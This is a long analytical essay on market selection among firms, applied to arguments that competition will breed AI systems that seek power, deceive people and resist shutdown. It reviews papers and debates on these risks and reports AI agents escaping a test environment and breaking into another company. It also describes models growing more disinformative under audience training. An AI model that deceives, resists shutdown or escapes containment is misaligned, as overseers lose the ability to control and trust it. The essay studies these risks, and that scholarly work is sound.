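In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. The economist Hopenhayn recounts that researchers in the 1950s combined this law with random shocks to individual firms and very successfully reproduced the spread of firm sizes.

Suppose that 1,000 firms of equal size each toss a coin every year, growing by a quarter on heads and shrinking by a fifth on tails. One head and one tail return a firm to its original size. After twenty years, about 21 firms will have tossed at least fifteen heads. Each will be more than nine times its original size, and together they will hold about 14 per cent of the industry, up from 2 per cent. Anyone who studied only those 21 firms would probably find habits that many of them shared, even though those habits had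 no effect on their growth.

Researchers can test whether firms' growth is entirely random in this way. If it is, a firm's size, productivity, profits and growth last year will not help to predict its growth this year. If any of them does help, something besides luck is at work, though the test will not necessarily show what.

### Four ways for an industry to improve

Most studies of market selection look at productivity, which is output per hour of work or per unit of all inputs combined. An industry's productivity can rise without selection if its firms improve. It can also rise because more productive firms gain market share or enter the industry, or because less productive firms leave.

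In a hypothetical industry, firm X improves and expands, firm Y stays as good as it was but shrinks, firm Z closes and firm N opens. Each firm's share is its share of the industry's hours worked.

| Firm | Share at start | Output per hour at start | Share at end | Output per hour at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 10 | 50% | 16 |
| Y | 40% | 12 | 30% | 12 |
| Z | 20% | 6 | – | – |
| N | – | – | 20% | 11 |
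| Whole industry | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 13.8 |

To divide up the rise of 3.8, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, prefer a formula that measures everything against the starting position. It resembles the Price equation, with extra terms for entry and exit:

Δ*P* = Σ*s*Δ*p* + Σ(*p* − *P*)Δ*s* + ΣΔ*s*Δ*p* + Σ*s′*(*p′* − *P*) − Σ*s*(*p* − *P*)

Here *s* is a firm's share, *p* is its productivity and *P* is the industry's productivity. Primes mark values at the end of the period. The first three sums cover firms that stayed throughout, the fourth covers entrants and the last covers firms that left. A second formula, close to one that Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev used for Israel, replaces the starting values with averages of the start and the end, which eliminates the third sum.

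| Source of the change | Measured from the start | Measured from averages |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within firms | +2.40 | +2.70 |
| Shifts of share between firms | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Improvement and share moving together | +0.60 | – |
| Entry of N | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| Exit of Z | +0.80 | +1.18 |
| Total | +3.80 | +3.80 |

Under the first formula, shifts of share between firms lowered the industry's productivity, because X began at the average and Y, which was above it, lost share. Under the second, they raised it, because X's improvement makes its expansion count as a gain. N's entry counts as a gain under the first formula and a loss under the second, because N is more productive than the old industry but less productive than the average of the old and the new.

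Foster and colleagues use both formulas because each has a weakness. If a plant overstates its hours in one year, it looks both larger and less productive than it is, and such errors show up in the first formula as false improvement within plants. The averaging in the second formula reduces the effect of these errors, but it also mixes some of the shift in shares into the improvement within firms. A third method, from Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, measures whether the more productive firms are larger at a given date, so it doesn't require tracking firms over time. In the example, the industry's productivity exceeds the simple average of its firms by 0.67 at the start and 0.80 at the end, so work has become slightly more concentrated in the more productive firms.

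### What the decompositions have found

American industries have enough turnover for selection to work on. Foster and colleagues report that more than one job in ten disappears every year and more than one in ten is new, with only about a tenth of this turnover occurring between industries. They found much less agreement about how much this turnover raises productivity. In the studies they reviewed, improvement within plants accounted for 23 to 100 per cent of growth in productivity measured against all inputs, and 79 to 120 per cent of growth in output per worker or per hour. A figure above 100 means that the net effect of everything else was to lower productivity.

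Some of this variation comes from the business cycle. In one study of American manufacturing, changes within plants contributed minus 12 per cent of productivity growth from 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, and 58 per cent over the next five years. Plants become less productive when orders fall, but the least productive ones also shrink or close, which raises average productivity.

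Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the same method to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly for 2000 to 2007. In the typical industry, shifts of share between firms accounted for 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and minus 1 per cent in Germany. Almost all the rest came from improvement within firms. There was little sign that selection was stronger in the two countries with freer markets. No industry stood out in all four countries. In textiles, the figure was 57 per cent in France and negative in the other three.

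These shares don't measure the strength of selection very well. If every firm improves quickly, selection will account for a small part of the total even when it is moving market shares about as fast as ever. And a firm that first improves and then expands may add little to the between-firm term, even though it grew because it improved.

### Cheap bread and profitable bakeries

Most of these studies also measure output by its value in money, which makes it hard to tell an efficient firm from one that charges high prices. Suppose two bakeries each use $100 of flour, labour and other inputs. One bakes 110 loaves and sells them at $1.10 each, for $121. The other bakes 100 and sells them at $1.30 each, for $130. The second looks more productive in the accounts, though the first makes more bread from the same inputs. If the second bakery survives and the first closes, the market has selected for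 profit and against physical efficiency.

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the effect of a plant's efficiency on its survival from the effect of demand for its products. They used American census data on eleven fairly uniform products, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete and raw cane sugar, for which plants reported physical quantities. Physically efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so earlier work that combined efficiency and demand had understated the effect of both on survival. Strong demand mattered more than efficiency. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones but charged less, so studies based on revenue had also understated how much entry contributes to productivity growth.

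This supports Alchian's view that markets select for realised profits. It also makes low prices ambiguous evidence, because a new plant may charge less because it is efficient or because customers don't know it yet.

### Whether better firms grow faster

In most models of selection, better firms grow faster than the rest of their industry. Dosi and colleagues tested this and found that, in the typical industry, a firm's productivity relative to its rivals accounted for 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in yearly sales growth, depending on the country. Nearly all of that came from changes in productivity rather than its initial level, which is hard to reconcile with models in which the more productive firms keep gaining share.

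Even the 14 to 19 per cent may be too high. A firm that wins a large order will have higher sales and more output per worker in the same year, although the market hasn't rewarded it for being efficient. Dosi and colleagues also thought the likely biases in their estimates would exaggerate the link.

They suggest that real selection might be hard to see because one industry can contain several smaller markets. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but few people choose between a small Fiat and a Ferrari. A Fiat factory could beat its direct competitors and still look unproductive beside Ferrari's. An improvement would still win customers within each smaller market, which might be why changes in productivity predict growth when its level doesn't. Testing this would require much more detailed product data.

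The evidence that profitable firms grow faster is also weak. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Secchi, 2010, with Giulio Bottazzi, Dosi and others) used large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but the link between growth and either productivity or profitability was much weaker, if it existed at all. Friedman's argument depends on profitable firms expanding, and in these industries they often did not. Many evidently behaved more like B in the three-firm market, which paid out most of its earnings, than like A.

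### Whether growth lasts

If firms had fixed reinvestment rules and steady returns, a firm that grew fast one year would grow fast the next. In *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (2007), Alex Coad followed about 10,000 French manufacturing firms for seven years. Small firms tended to grow more slowly after a fast year, and they seldom had two extreme years in a row. Larger firms showed some persistence. Simple random growth predicts neither pattern, and the small firms' growth was even less persistent than random growth would be.

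A firm's level of productivity also seems to persist more than its rate of improvement. Foster and colleagues report that highly productive plants tend to remain so, while plants that improve quickly often fall back.

There are also lasting differences between firms that productivity doesn't capture. In the typical industry Dosi and colleagues studied, fixed characteristics of individual firms accounted for about a fifth to nearly half of the variation in growth, depending on the country. Some of this could be chance, since even firms that grow at random will differ in their average growth over six or seven years. The rest might reflect slowly changing routines, knowledge and culture, as Dosi and colleagues suggest. A settled habit of seeking growth could produce lasting differences of this kind, but so could a good location or an unusually loyal customer.

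A firm can have a lasting drive to grow even if its growth is erratic. It might put nearly all its earnings into expansion every year and still have bad years because a product fails or a customer leaves. To detect such a drive, researchers would have to track investment decisions as well as sales, and compare the investment with what each firm could afford. The studies of productivity and profit were not designed to measure this drive, so they provide little direct evidence about whether markets favour it.

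### A weaker response in the United States

Selection also varies in strength over time. American jobs move between businesses less than they did a few decades ago. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that businesses' hiring and firing had become less responsive to productivity. Shocks to businesses, such as sudden changes in productivity, had grown, so smaller shocks can't explain the decline. A 2018 version of the work estimated that after 2000, young high-technology firms in manufacturing responded about half as strongly as at their 1990s peak, and those across the whole economy about two-thirds as strongly.

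This implies that productive firms gain workers relative to less productive rivals more slowly than they used to. Decker and colleagues attribute the slowdown to rising frictions, meaning anything that makes it harder for a business to expand or contract.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised the worry that the years after 2000 include the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, while the earlier years contain nothing like it. A recession does not automatically weaken selection. According to *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, jobs in American manufacturing moved between employers more during recessions from the late 1940s to the 1990s, and movement towards productive plants was especially intense from 1977 to 1987. But a credit crisis could stop good firms from borrowing to expand, so the comparison would be more convincing if it held without the crisis years.

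### Strong selection at the edges, or over decades

Someone who believes in strong selection can reply that yearly data on surviving firms miss its effect, which is that the worst firms disappear. Dosi and colleagues could not test this in their four countries because their data didn't distinguish firms that had closed from firms that had stopped reporting.

Good evidence supports part of the reply. Foster and colleagues found that many studies agree that unproductive plants are more likely to close, even among plants of similar size and age. In Borel's game, by contrast, nothing about a player predicts when he stops. Plants that would close within a year held about 2 per cent of American manufacturing employment, and plants that had opened within the past year held about 1 per cent. Over ten years, the figures were 28 and 26 per cent. Entry and exit therefore tend to have a small role in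 yearly studies and a large one in ten-year studies.

The contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth depends a good deal on the country. Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2015), in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, found that in Chile and Korea entry and exit accounted for more of manufacturing productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. An earlier version, whose authors include Kehoe and Ruhl, cites results from the same method in which entry and exit accounted for 25 per cent of productivity growth in American manufacturing and 72 per cent in China.

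Exit is still an imprecise filter. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative group of new independent American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but more profitable ones were not, and the two measures together explained only a modest part of which firms failed. Selection also affected growth more in services, in low-technology industries and in less concentrated ones, so these results give little reason to expect strong selection among a few AI developers. Dosi and Pereira describe markets in which unproductive firms keep surviving, with no sign that competition is becoming more likely to remove them.

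Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) found that when more firms entered an American manufacturing industry, productivity differences between firms widened and productivity growth slowed for a while, especially in high technology. This fits the idea that an innovation attracts many start-ups trying different things, some of which fail later. A researcher who stopped measuring before those failures would miss most of the selection.

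A weak link between a firm's kind and its yearly growth can be compatible with a large change in an industry over decades. Suppose that half of several hundred firms have A's growth rate of 18 per cent, half have B's 10 per cent, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, roughly the spread of growth rates in French industries. The difference between the two kinds then explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in yearly growth, and in a single year a firm of A's kind outgrows one of B's kind just 60 per cent of the time. But if the two kinds start with equal capital, A's kind will hold nearly 90 per cent of the total after thirty years, because luck largely cancels out across hundreds of firms while the difference in growth compounds.

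This works only if the advantage lasts for thirty years, and there is little evidence that it does. In the hypothetical industry, averaging each firm's growth over four years would raise the explained share from 3 to about 11 per cent, because good and bad years offset one another. When Dosi and colleagues compared averages over three or four years, productivity accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the differences in growth, no more than in their yearly data. Four years is a short time, but if yearly luck were hiding a strong and steady advantage, the explained share should have begun to rise.

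## Judging the argument that competition gives AI firms a drive to grow

Records from ordinary industries contain little direct evidence that markets favour firms with a drive to grow. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, makes the best-known evolutionary argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce a similar drive in AI systems, rather than in the firms that build them, leading to agents that seek power, deceive people and resist shutdown. Parts of his argument also apply to firms, though these are not always the parts that sound most alarming.

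### What selection acts on at each step

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. A year later, in *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) was less cautious and called some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection", meaning that AI systems will to some extent pursue ends that people did not intend.

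He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. It requires no bad intentions, and an AI that takes over a task and puts somebody out of work can count. Any firm that takes customers from a rival can count too. A drive to grow has to mean more than this, or the conclusion would be true of every successful business.

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions for the first premise. He expects variation because users will adapt AI agents to their own purposes. In his example, one company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. Both could be running the same model with different instructions, so the variation is in the combination of model and instructions. The developers of such models could still all have an equally strong drive to grow.

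Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, occurs because developers base new systems on old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments. This reuse preserves features of models, but not a firm's habit of putting its earnings into expansion.

His own example of web browsers shows how little a product's fate can matter to the firm that makes it. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, the browser made by Microsoft's rival Google. Microsoft nevertheless remained one of the largest companies in the world.

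The remaining condition is that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks an AI could spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because its operators would find it hard to do without. If one system is easy to switch off and another runs half of a company's operations, the operators are more likely to switch off the first. This does carry over to firms. Governments rescued several large banks in 2008 because they feared the effects of their failure. An AI firm that hospitals and power companies depended on could survive for the same reason, even if it never planned to become indispensable.

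Hendrycks also argues that an agent with weaker moral constraints will generally outperform one with stronger constraints, because it has more options. An essay on the blog Ethical Psychology (2023) argues similarly that where deceiving regulators is lucrative and hard to detect, a business that does it will probably beat a more principled one. This reasoning holds as long as others treat the two firms alike. But a constraint that others can see and value can give a firm more options than it removes. For example, a lender may trust only a firm that binds itself to repay, and a hospital may buy only from a firm that lets inspectors in.

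One step in the argument is directly about firms. Hendrycks expects companies to let AIs make more and more decisions, and to stop checking the results after months without an error. According to *AI and Evolution*, a summary of the argument, businesses that hand more of their work to AIs will outperform the rest. If this is true, selection will make a routine, the habit of delegating, more common. It doesn't follow that firms will become keener on growth, unless they also give their AIs open-ended orders such as "find new ways to make money".

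Hendrycks cites a long trend towards AI that people understand less as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect, whereas today's language models learn for themselves and surprise their makers. But researchers switched to the newer methods because they worked better, and many did so without changing employers. In terms of the Price equation, much of this change probably happened within firms rather than through shifts of share between them.

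His point about speed also doesn't apply to firms. He thinks millions of generations of AI could pass in a human lifetime, which would give selection time to produce complicated traits. If a firm takes three years to fail, selection among firms has far fewer generations in which to act.

### Why dogs are not wolves

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential success, but they deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding met them too, but breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, so meekness and obedience, the opposite of selfishness, spread in many breeds. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad sense of "natural selection" to show that it applies to AI, then a narrow sense, blind selection, to predict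 its results.

They count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify fully for now, because people decide which ones to develop and release. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could likewise develop AI weapons to be dangerous.

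Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever AI might learn what its makers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. They answer that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the one before without provoking the designers to select against it. That seems a fair reply to an evolutionary argument. As Boudry and Friederich admit, it does not rule out harm from a deceptive AI that acquired its motives in some other way.

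They then ask whether a ruthless market could undo the breeders' work, and look at two older technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety.

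Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways that nobody has listed, and its makers understand it poorly. But plant breeders knew nothing about DNA and sometimes bred a poisonous potato by accident, and their selection still wasn't blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

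The airline example is more reassuring about aeroplanes than about firms. Airlines became safer and also grew enormously, because safe airlines attract more passengers. Similarly, customers can select for a polite and obedient chatbot while their payments go to the company that spends the most on chips, so a docile product is almost no evidence that the firm selling it is restrained.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. A firm that funds its expansion from its own earnings is a little like such a system, since it can grow without anyone else's approval. A developer that must go back to investors every year has much less control over its own growth. Both firms have boards and must obey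 the law, so the house cat is probably a better comparison than a feral animal.

### Many breeders, several stages

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more pessimistic view in a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, as given in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

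An ecosystem of this kind already exists in Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved there, including some that live off other parasites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought that some methods for developing AI were getting closer to this. They pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that this is a breeding programme, because people chose the tests that decide which versions are better.

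Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had three main objections to the comparison with domestic animals:

- Copying and changing an openly available model is cheap, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help to decide which versions spread.
- Selection acts at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for whatever keeps people's attention, and the market may reward an early release over a safe one.
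- Breeders select cattle for milk or dogs for their coats, which doesn't make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which might.

They also warned that imperfect control could make matters worse. If people try to eliminate self-copying systems and miss some, those left will tend to be the ones that were hardest to find or remove. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria for the same reason. The researchers therefore want control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

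Boudry is not persuaded that many selectors amount to blind selection. The thousands of farmers who produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages were still breeders, he argues, even though they had no central plan. Since people want different things, he expects their choices to pull AI in different directions, as happened with dogs. If a platform breeds an AI to be addictive, he blames the owners' wish for profit, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

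In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, for example, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They also think there is a trade-off between making a system useful and keeping it controllable. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, but don't claim that this is evolution yet.

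Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that breeders have nearly always judged by outward traits. That is true, but a breeder's mistake, such as a poisonous potato, harms far fewer people than a widely used AI could. A reader of his essay raised a different problem, that OpenAI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident casts doubt on how well developers control their systems, but it isn't evidence that generations of selection had given those systems a drive of their own.

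Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and they disagree mainly about how near the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. For firms, a rough measure would be the share of their expansion that they could pay for without asking anyone.

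One of Boudry's arguments seems to make the case for self-preservation stronger for firms than for AI. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on designs and training methods, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". A company is such a system. It can go bankrupt, it keeps its name and bank account for decades, and its managers know it could fail. So the step from competition to self-preservation is easier to defend for a company than for a language model that does nothing until someone types a question.

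### What the people who choose firms want

Customers, investors, staff and regulators all help decide which AI firms grow, and all of them can think ahead. That doesn't make them breeders, so we don't need to ask what they are breeding for. A dog breeder pictures the puppies when choosing which dogs to mate, but someone who subscribes to a chatbot has no picture of the future AI industry.

Darwin described "unconscious selection", which falls between natural selection and deliberate breeding. People favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Most selection among AI firms probably works this way. Each person chooses deliberately and gets roughly what they wanted, but nobody chooses the combined effect of these choices.

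Customers reward restraint when they can tell that a lack of it would hurt them. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* predicts, for example, that companies will hurry to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide, because users want safe products. But customers have no such reason to punish a company for buying up electricity or hiring lobbyists, because the harm falls mostly on other people and the extra computing power may improve the product.

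Investors favour expansion when they expect it to be profitable and restraint when they doubt it. They have little reason to care whether rapid growth harms people outside the firm, unless the harm leads to lawsuits or new laws. Staff have mixed motives. A researcher with several job offers can refuse to work at a reckless firm, but may also own shares that gain value as their employer grows, and may prefer to work where there is the most computing power.

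Regulators can change the direction of selection if they catch enough offenders. Suppose firms that obey a safety rule grow by 10 per cent a year. Firms that break it grow by 13 per cent, or lose half their capital in a year when the regulator catches them. If the regulator catches one offender in ten each year, offenders grow by 6.7 per cent on average and lose market share. If it catches one in fifty, they grow by 11.7 per cent and gain share. The two groups grow equally fast if it catches just under 5 per cent of offenders a year. If the penalty were only a fine that firms could easily afford, the regulator would have to catch considerably more of them. A government that wants its own country's firms to win may not try very hard to catch offenders.

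These choices also come one after another, and selection at a later stage can outweigh earlier selection for restraint. Suppose there are 100 start-ups, half of them restrained and half seeking to expand. Good researchers prefer the restrained ones, so 30 restrained start-ups and 20 expansive ones find enough staff. Investors then fund one in five of the remaining restrained start-ups and three in five of the expansive ones, which leaves 6 restrained firms and 12 expansive ones.

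Boudry's point about diverse breeders partly applies here too. If customers want many different things, small specialist firms can do well, and no single type of firm has to win. But people who wanted sheepdogs and people who wanted lapdogs did not need the same scarce material, whereas a hospital and a bank both need AI that runs on computing power. A developer with more of it may be able to serve both better, even though they want different things from AI. Expansion can therefore become common even if no customer cares about it. The effect would be weaker if cheap, small models were good enough for most purposes.

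### If firms come to need people less

Hendrycks notes, in a remark that bears on firms, that animals and people often help those who can help them in return. He thinks this gives an AI a reason to help us only while we have something to offer. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues develop a similar idea about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and participation to function. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if no AI plots against anyone.

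For a firm, the argument runs roughly as follows. A company that needs thousands of engineers has to offer work they are willing to do, and it may have to drop a project if enough of them refuse. If AI does most of the engineering, refusals matter less. As wages shrink across the economy, households have less to spend, so companies gain more by selling to one another and to governments. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work. Companies can also use their money to buy political influence, which can lead to rules that make them richer. Firms that keep employees for the employees' sake have higher costs and tend to lose out.

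This is mainly a claim that some forces that now hold back expansion would disappear, so that any existing drive to grow would meet less resistance, rather than a claim that selection produces the drive. *Instrumental succession* describes a related path for AI itself, in which people set a system growing for their own reasons and it passes beyond their control simply by continuing to grow. *Instrumental succession* describes it as unlikely, though, that an AI without one overriding final goal would then pursue a single end at any cost.

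There are good reasons to doubt that the discipline would fade so completely. People own firms, directly or through pension funds, and they could still sell their shares or replace the managers. If a few very rich people held all this power, most of humanity would have lost influence, but the firms would be serving those few people's wishes rather than a drive of their own. Companies may also still need people for the tasks that AI does badly, and those tasks could become more valuable as the rest become cheap.

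Influence doesn't always depend on work, either. Pensioners have a lot of political power in most democracies. Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and gas and still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and some other oil states are not democracies. People could also use AI to notice that they were losing influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore seems strongest where institutions are already weak, or where change comes faster than voters and courts can respond.

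### Telling a selected drive from an intended one

A firm's drive to grow can come from its founders or investors, without selection. Managers may also see that more computing power would help with almost anything they want to do. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this idea, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A company trying to cure cancer and one trying to sell advertisements can both conclude that they need more chips, even if neither has a rival.

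The different origins should leave different traces.

| Where the drive came from | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among firms | Of all the firms that started at about the same time, those keenest on expansion at the start later gained share | Nearly all of them were just as keen before any had failed or fallen behind |
| The founders' intentions | Plans for expansion predate serious competition and weaken when the founders lose control | An outsider takes over and the firm expands as hard as before |
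| Investors' demands | Firms change their plans around funding rounds, and firms with the same backers behave alike | Firms that need no outside money expand just as hard |
| Fear of rivals | Spending jumps after a rival announces a larger computer, and falls when rivals hold back | Spending follows its own schedule whatever rivals do |

These explanations can be true together. A market can select firms for the ambition their founders gave them. Investors can both select firms and change their habits, by funding the most ambitious applicants and then urging them to be even more ambitious.

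Sudden changes in the rewards for growth would be especially informative. If expansion became unprofitable, managers who wanted growth only for profit would cut back as soon as they realized this. Firms that expanded out of settled routine would continue for longer, and the industry would change mainly as they ran out of money. But a founder who loves size for its own sake would also keep expanding, so a researcher would still need to know whether the firm behaved this way before competition had driven any firms out.

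Judging this argument requires records of the firms that failed, including start-ups that never found a backer. Founders' promises to investors are poor evidence of what they wanted, because a founder who privately wanted a small company had the same reason to promise a large one.

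## Testing the argument on AI companies and simulated markets

Researchers would find it very hard to assemble a complete record of the AI start-ups that failed and how keen each one was to expand. In a simulation this is easy, because they can keep data on every bankrupt firm. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used language models to build such a simulation of a market.

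### A market in arithmetic

The researchers put twenty copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to work on arithmetic problems for pay. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents got the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. The ancestral prompt was two plain sentences about working for an arithmetic-answering service and submitting a number. The researchers made variants by having the same model rewrite an existing prompt "with variation".

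Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 a round for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The researchers ran two kinds of market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token it writes (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one).

An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. A new agent replaces it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five survivors with the highest earnings per round. So the market has variation, heredity and differential success. The agents never learn the payment rule, get no feedback and have no memory, so none of them can scheme or even try to do better.

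The researchers ran each market ten times, and also ran ten neutral populations with no payments at all. The averages were:

| | Correct answers, round 1 | Round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Late prompts in the accuracy market had phrases like "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market had phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

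The payment rules explain why the populations moved so fast. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80 per cent of its answers right. At 37 per cent it loses 215 units a round on average, and its savings last about five rounds. By the end, the average agent was earning 70 units a round. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent was still at 160 when the experiment stopped, so it was losing 60 units a round. Some agents may have been in profit, but selection in this market had mostly favoured agents that ran out of money more slowly than the others.

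Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing in the payment rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working and lowered accuracy. Holm and colleagues found the same confounded selection in their simulated industries, but here it occurred in agents that could do the sums.

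### Selection or drift

Prompts might also change in one direction just because a model keeps rewriting them. The researchers used the neutral populations to check for this. Every round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts, so the prompts varied and were inherited, but no agent had an advantage.

Accuracy in these populations still rose by 29 points. The rise was large but not statistically significant with ten runs and a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, which would be unsurprising given how bare the ancestor was.

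Accuracy ended 57 points lower in the token market than in the neutral populations, and 27 points higher in the accuracy market. The case for selection is therefore stronger in the token market, where selection had to overcome any drift towards longer working. Drift probably caused less than half of the accuracy market's 57-point rise, because the neutral populations replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74, so the neutral prompts had been rewritten more. The accuracy market's greater use of tokens could be drift, since it did not differ significantly from the neutral level. The researchers attribute the other three changes to selection.

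The neutral runs estimate how much of the change comes from transmission, as the Price equation defines it. Nobody can run a real AI industry in which firms fail at random, so an observer who sees AI companies becoming keener on expansion has no such baseline.

The family trees show that selection was strong in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. On average, 1.3 of the original twenty lines survived, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral populations.

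The experiment was limited to one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated, and no market charged for both mistakes and tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method in which a programmer decides what counts as success. By Boudry's standard it is a breeding programme, because people wrote the rule for which agents get copied. But it is at least the kind of breeding that Darwin called unconscious, because nobody wanted bad arithmetic.

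The experiment's biggest limit as a test of the claim about AI firms is that its agents cannot grow. A surplus keeps an agent alive longer and may get its prompt copied, but the agent can't spend it on more capacity. The experiment supports the idea that a market can fill up with a trait nobody asked for. It doesn't support the idea that this trait will be a drive to expand, and in the token market the trait was closer to laziness.

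### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also found that competition had side effects, but no model in their study went bankrupt or left descendants. They gave two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model played twenty people with different personas, who each chose between the messages. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought.

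Trained models usually beat their untrained versions, winning up to 57.5 per cent of the time. They also produced harmful messages more often in nine out of ten combinations of model and type of harm, though the rates were often low. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

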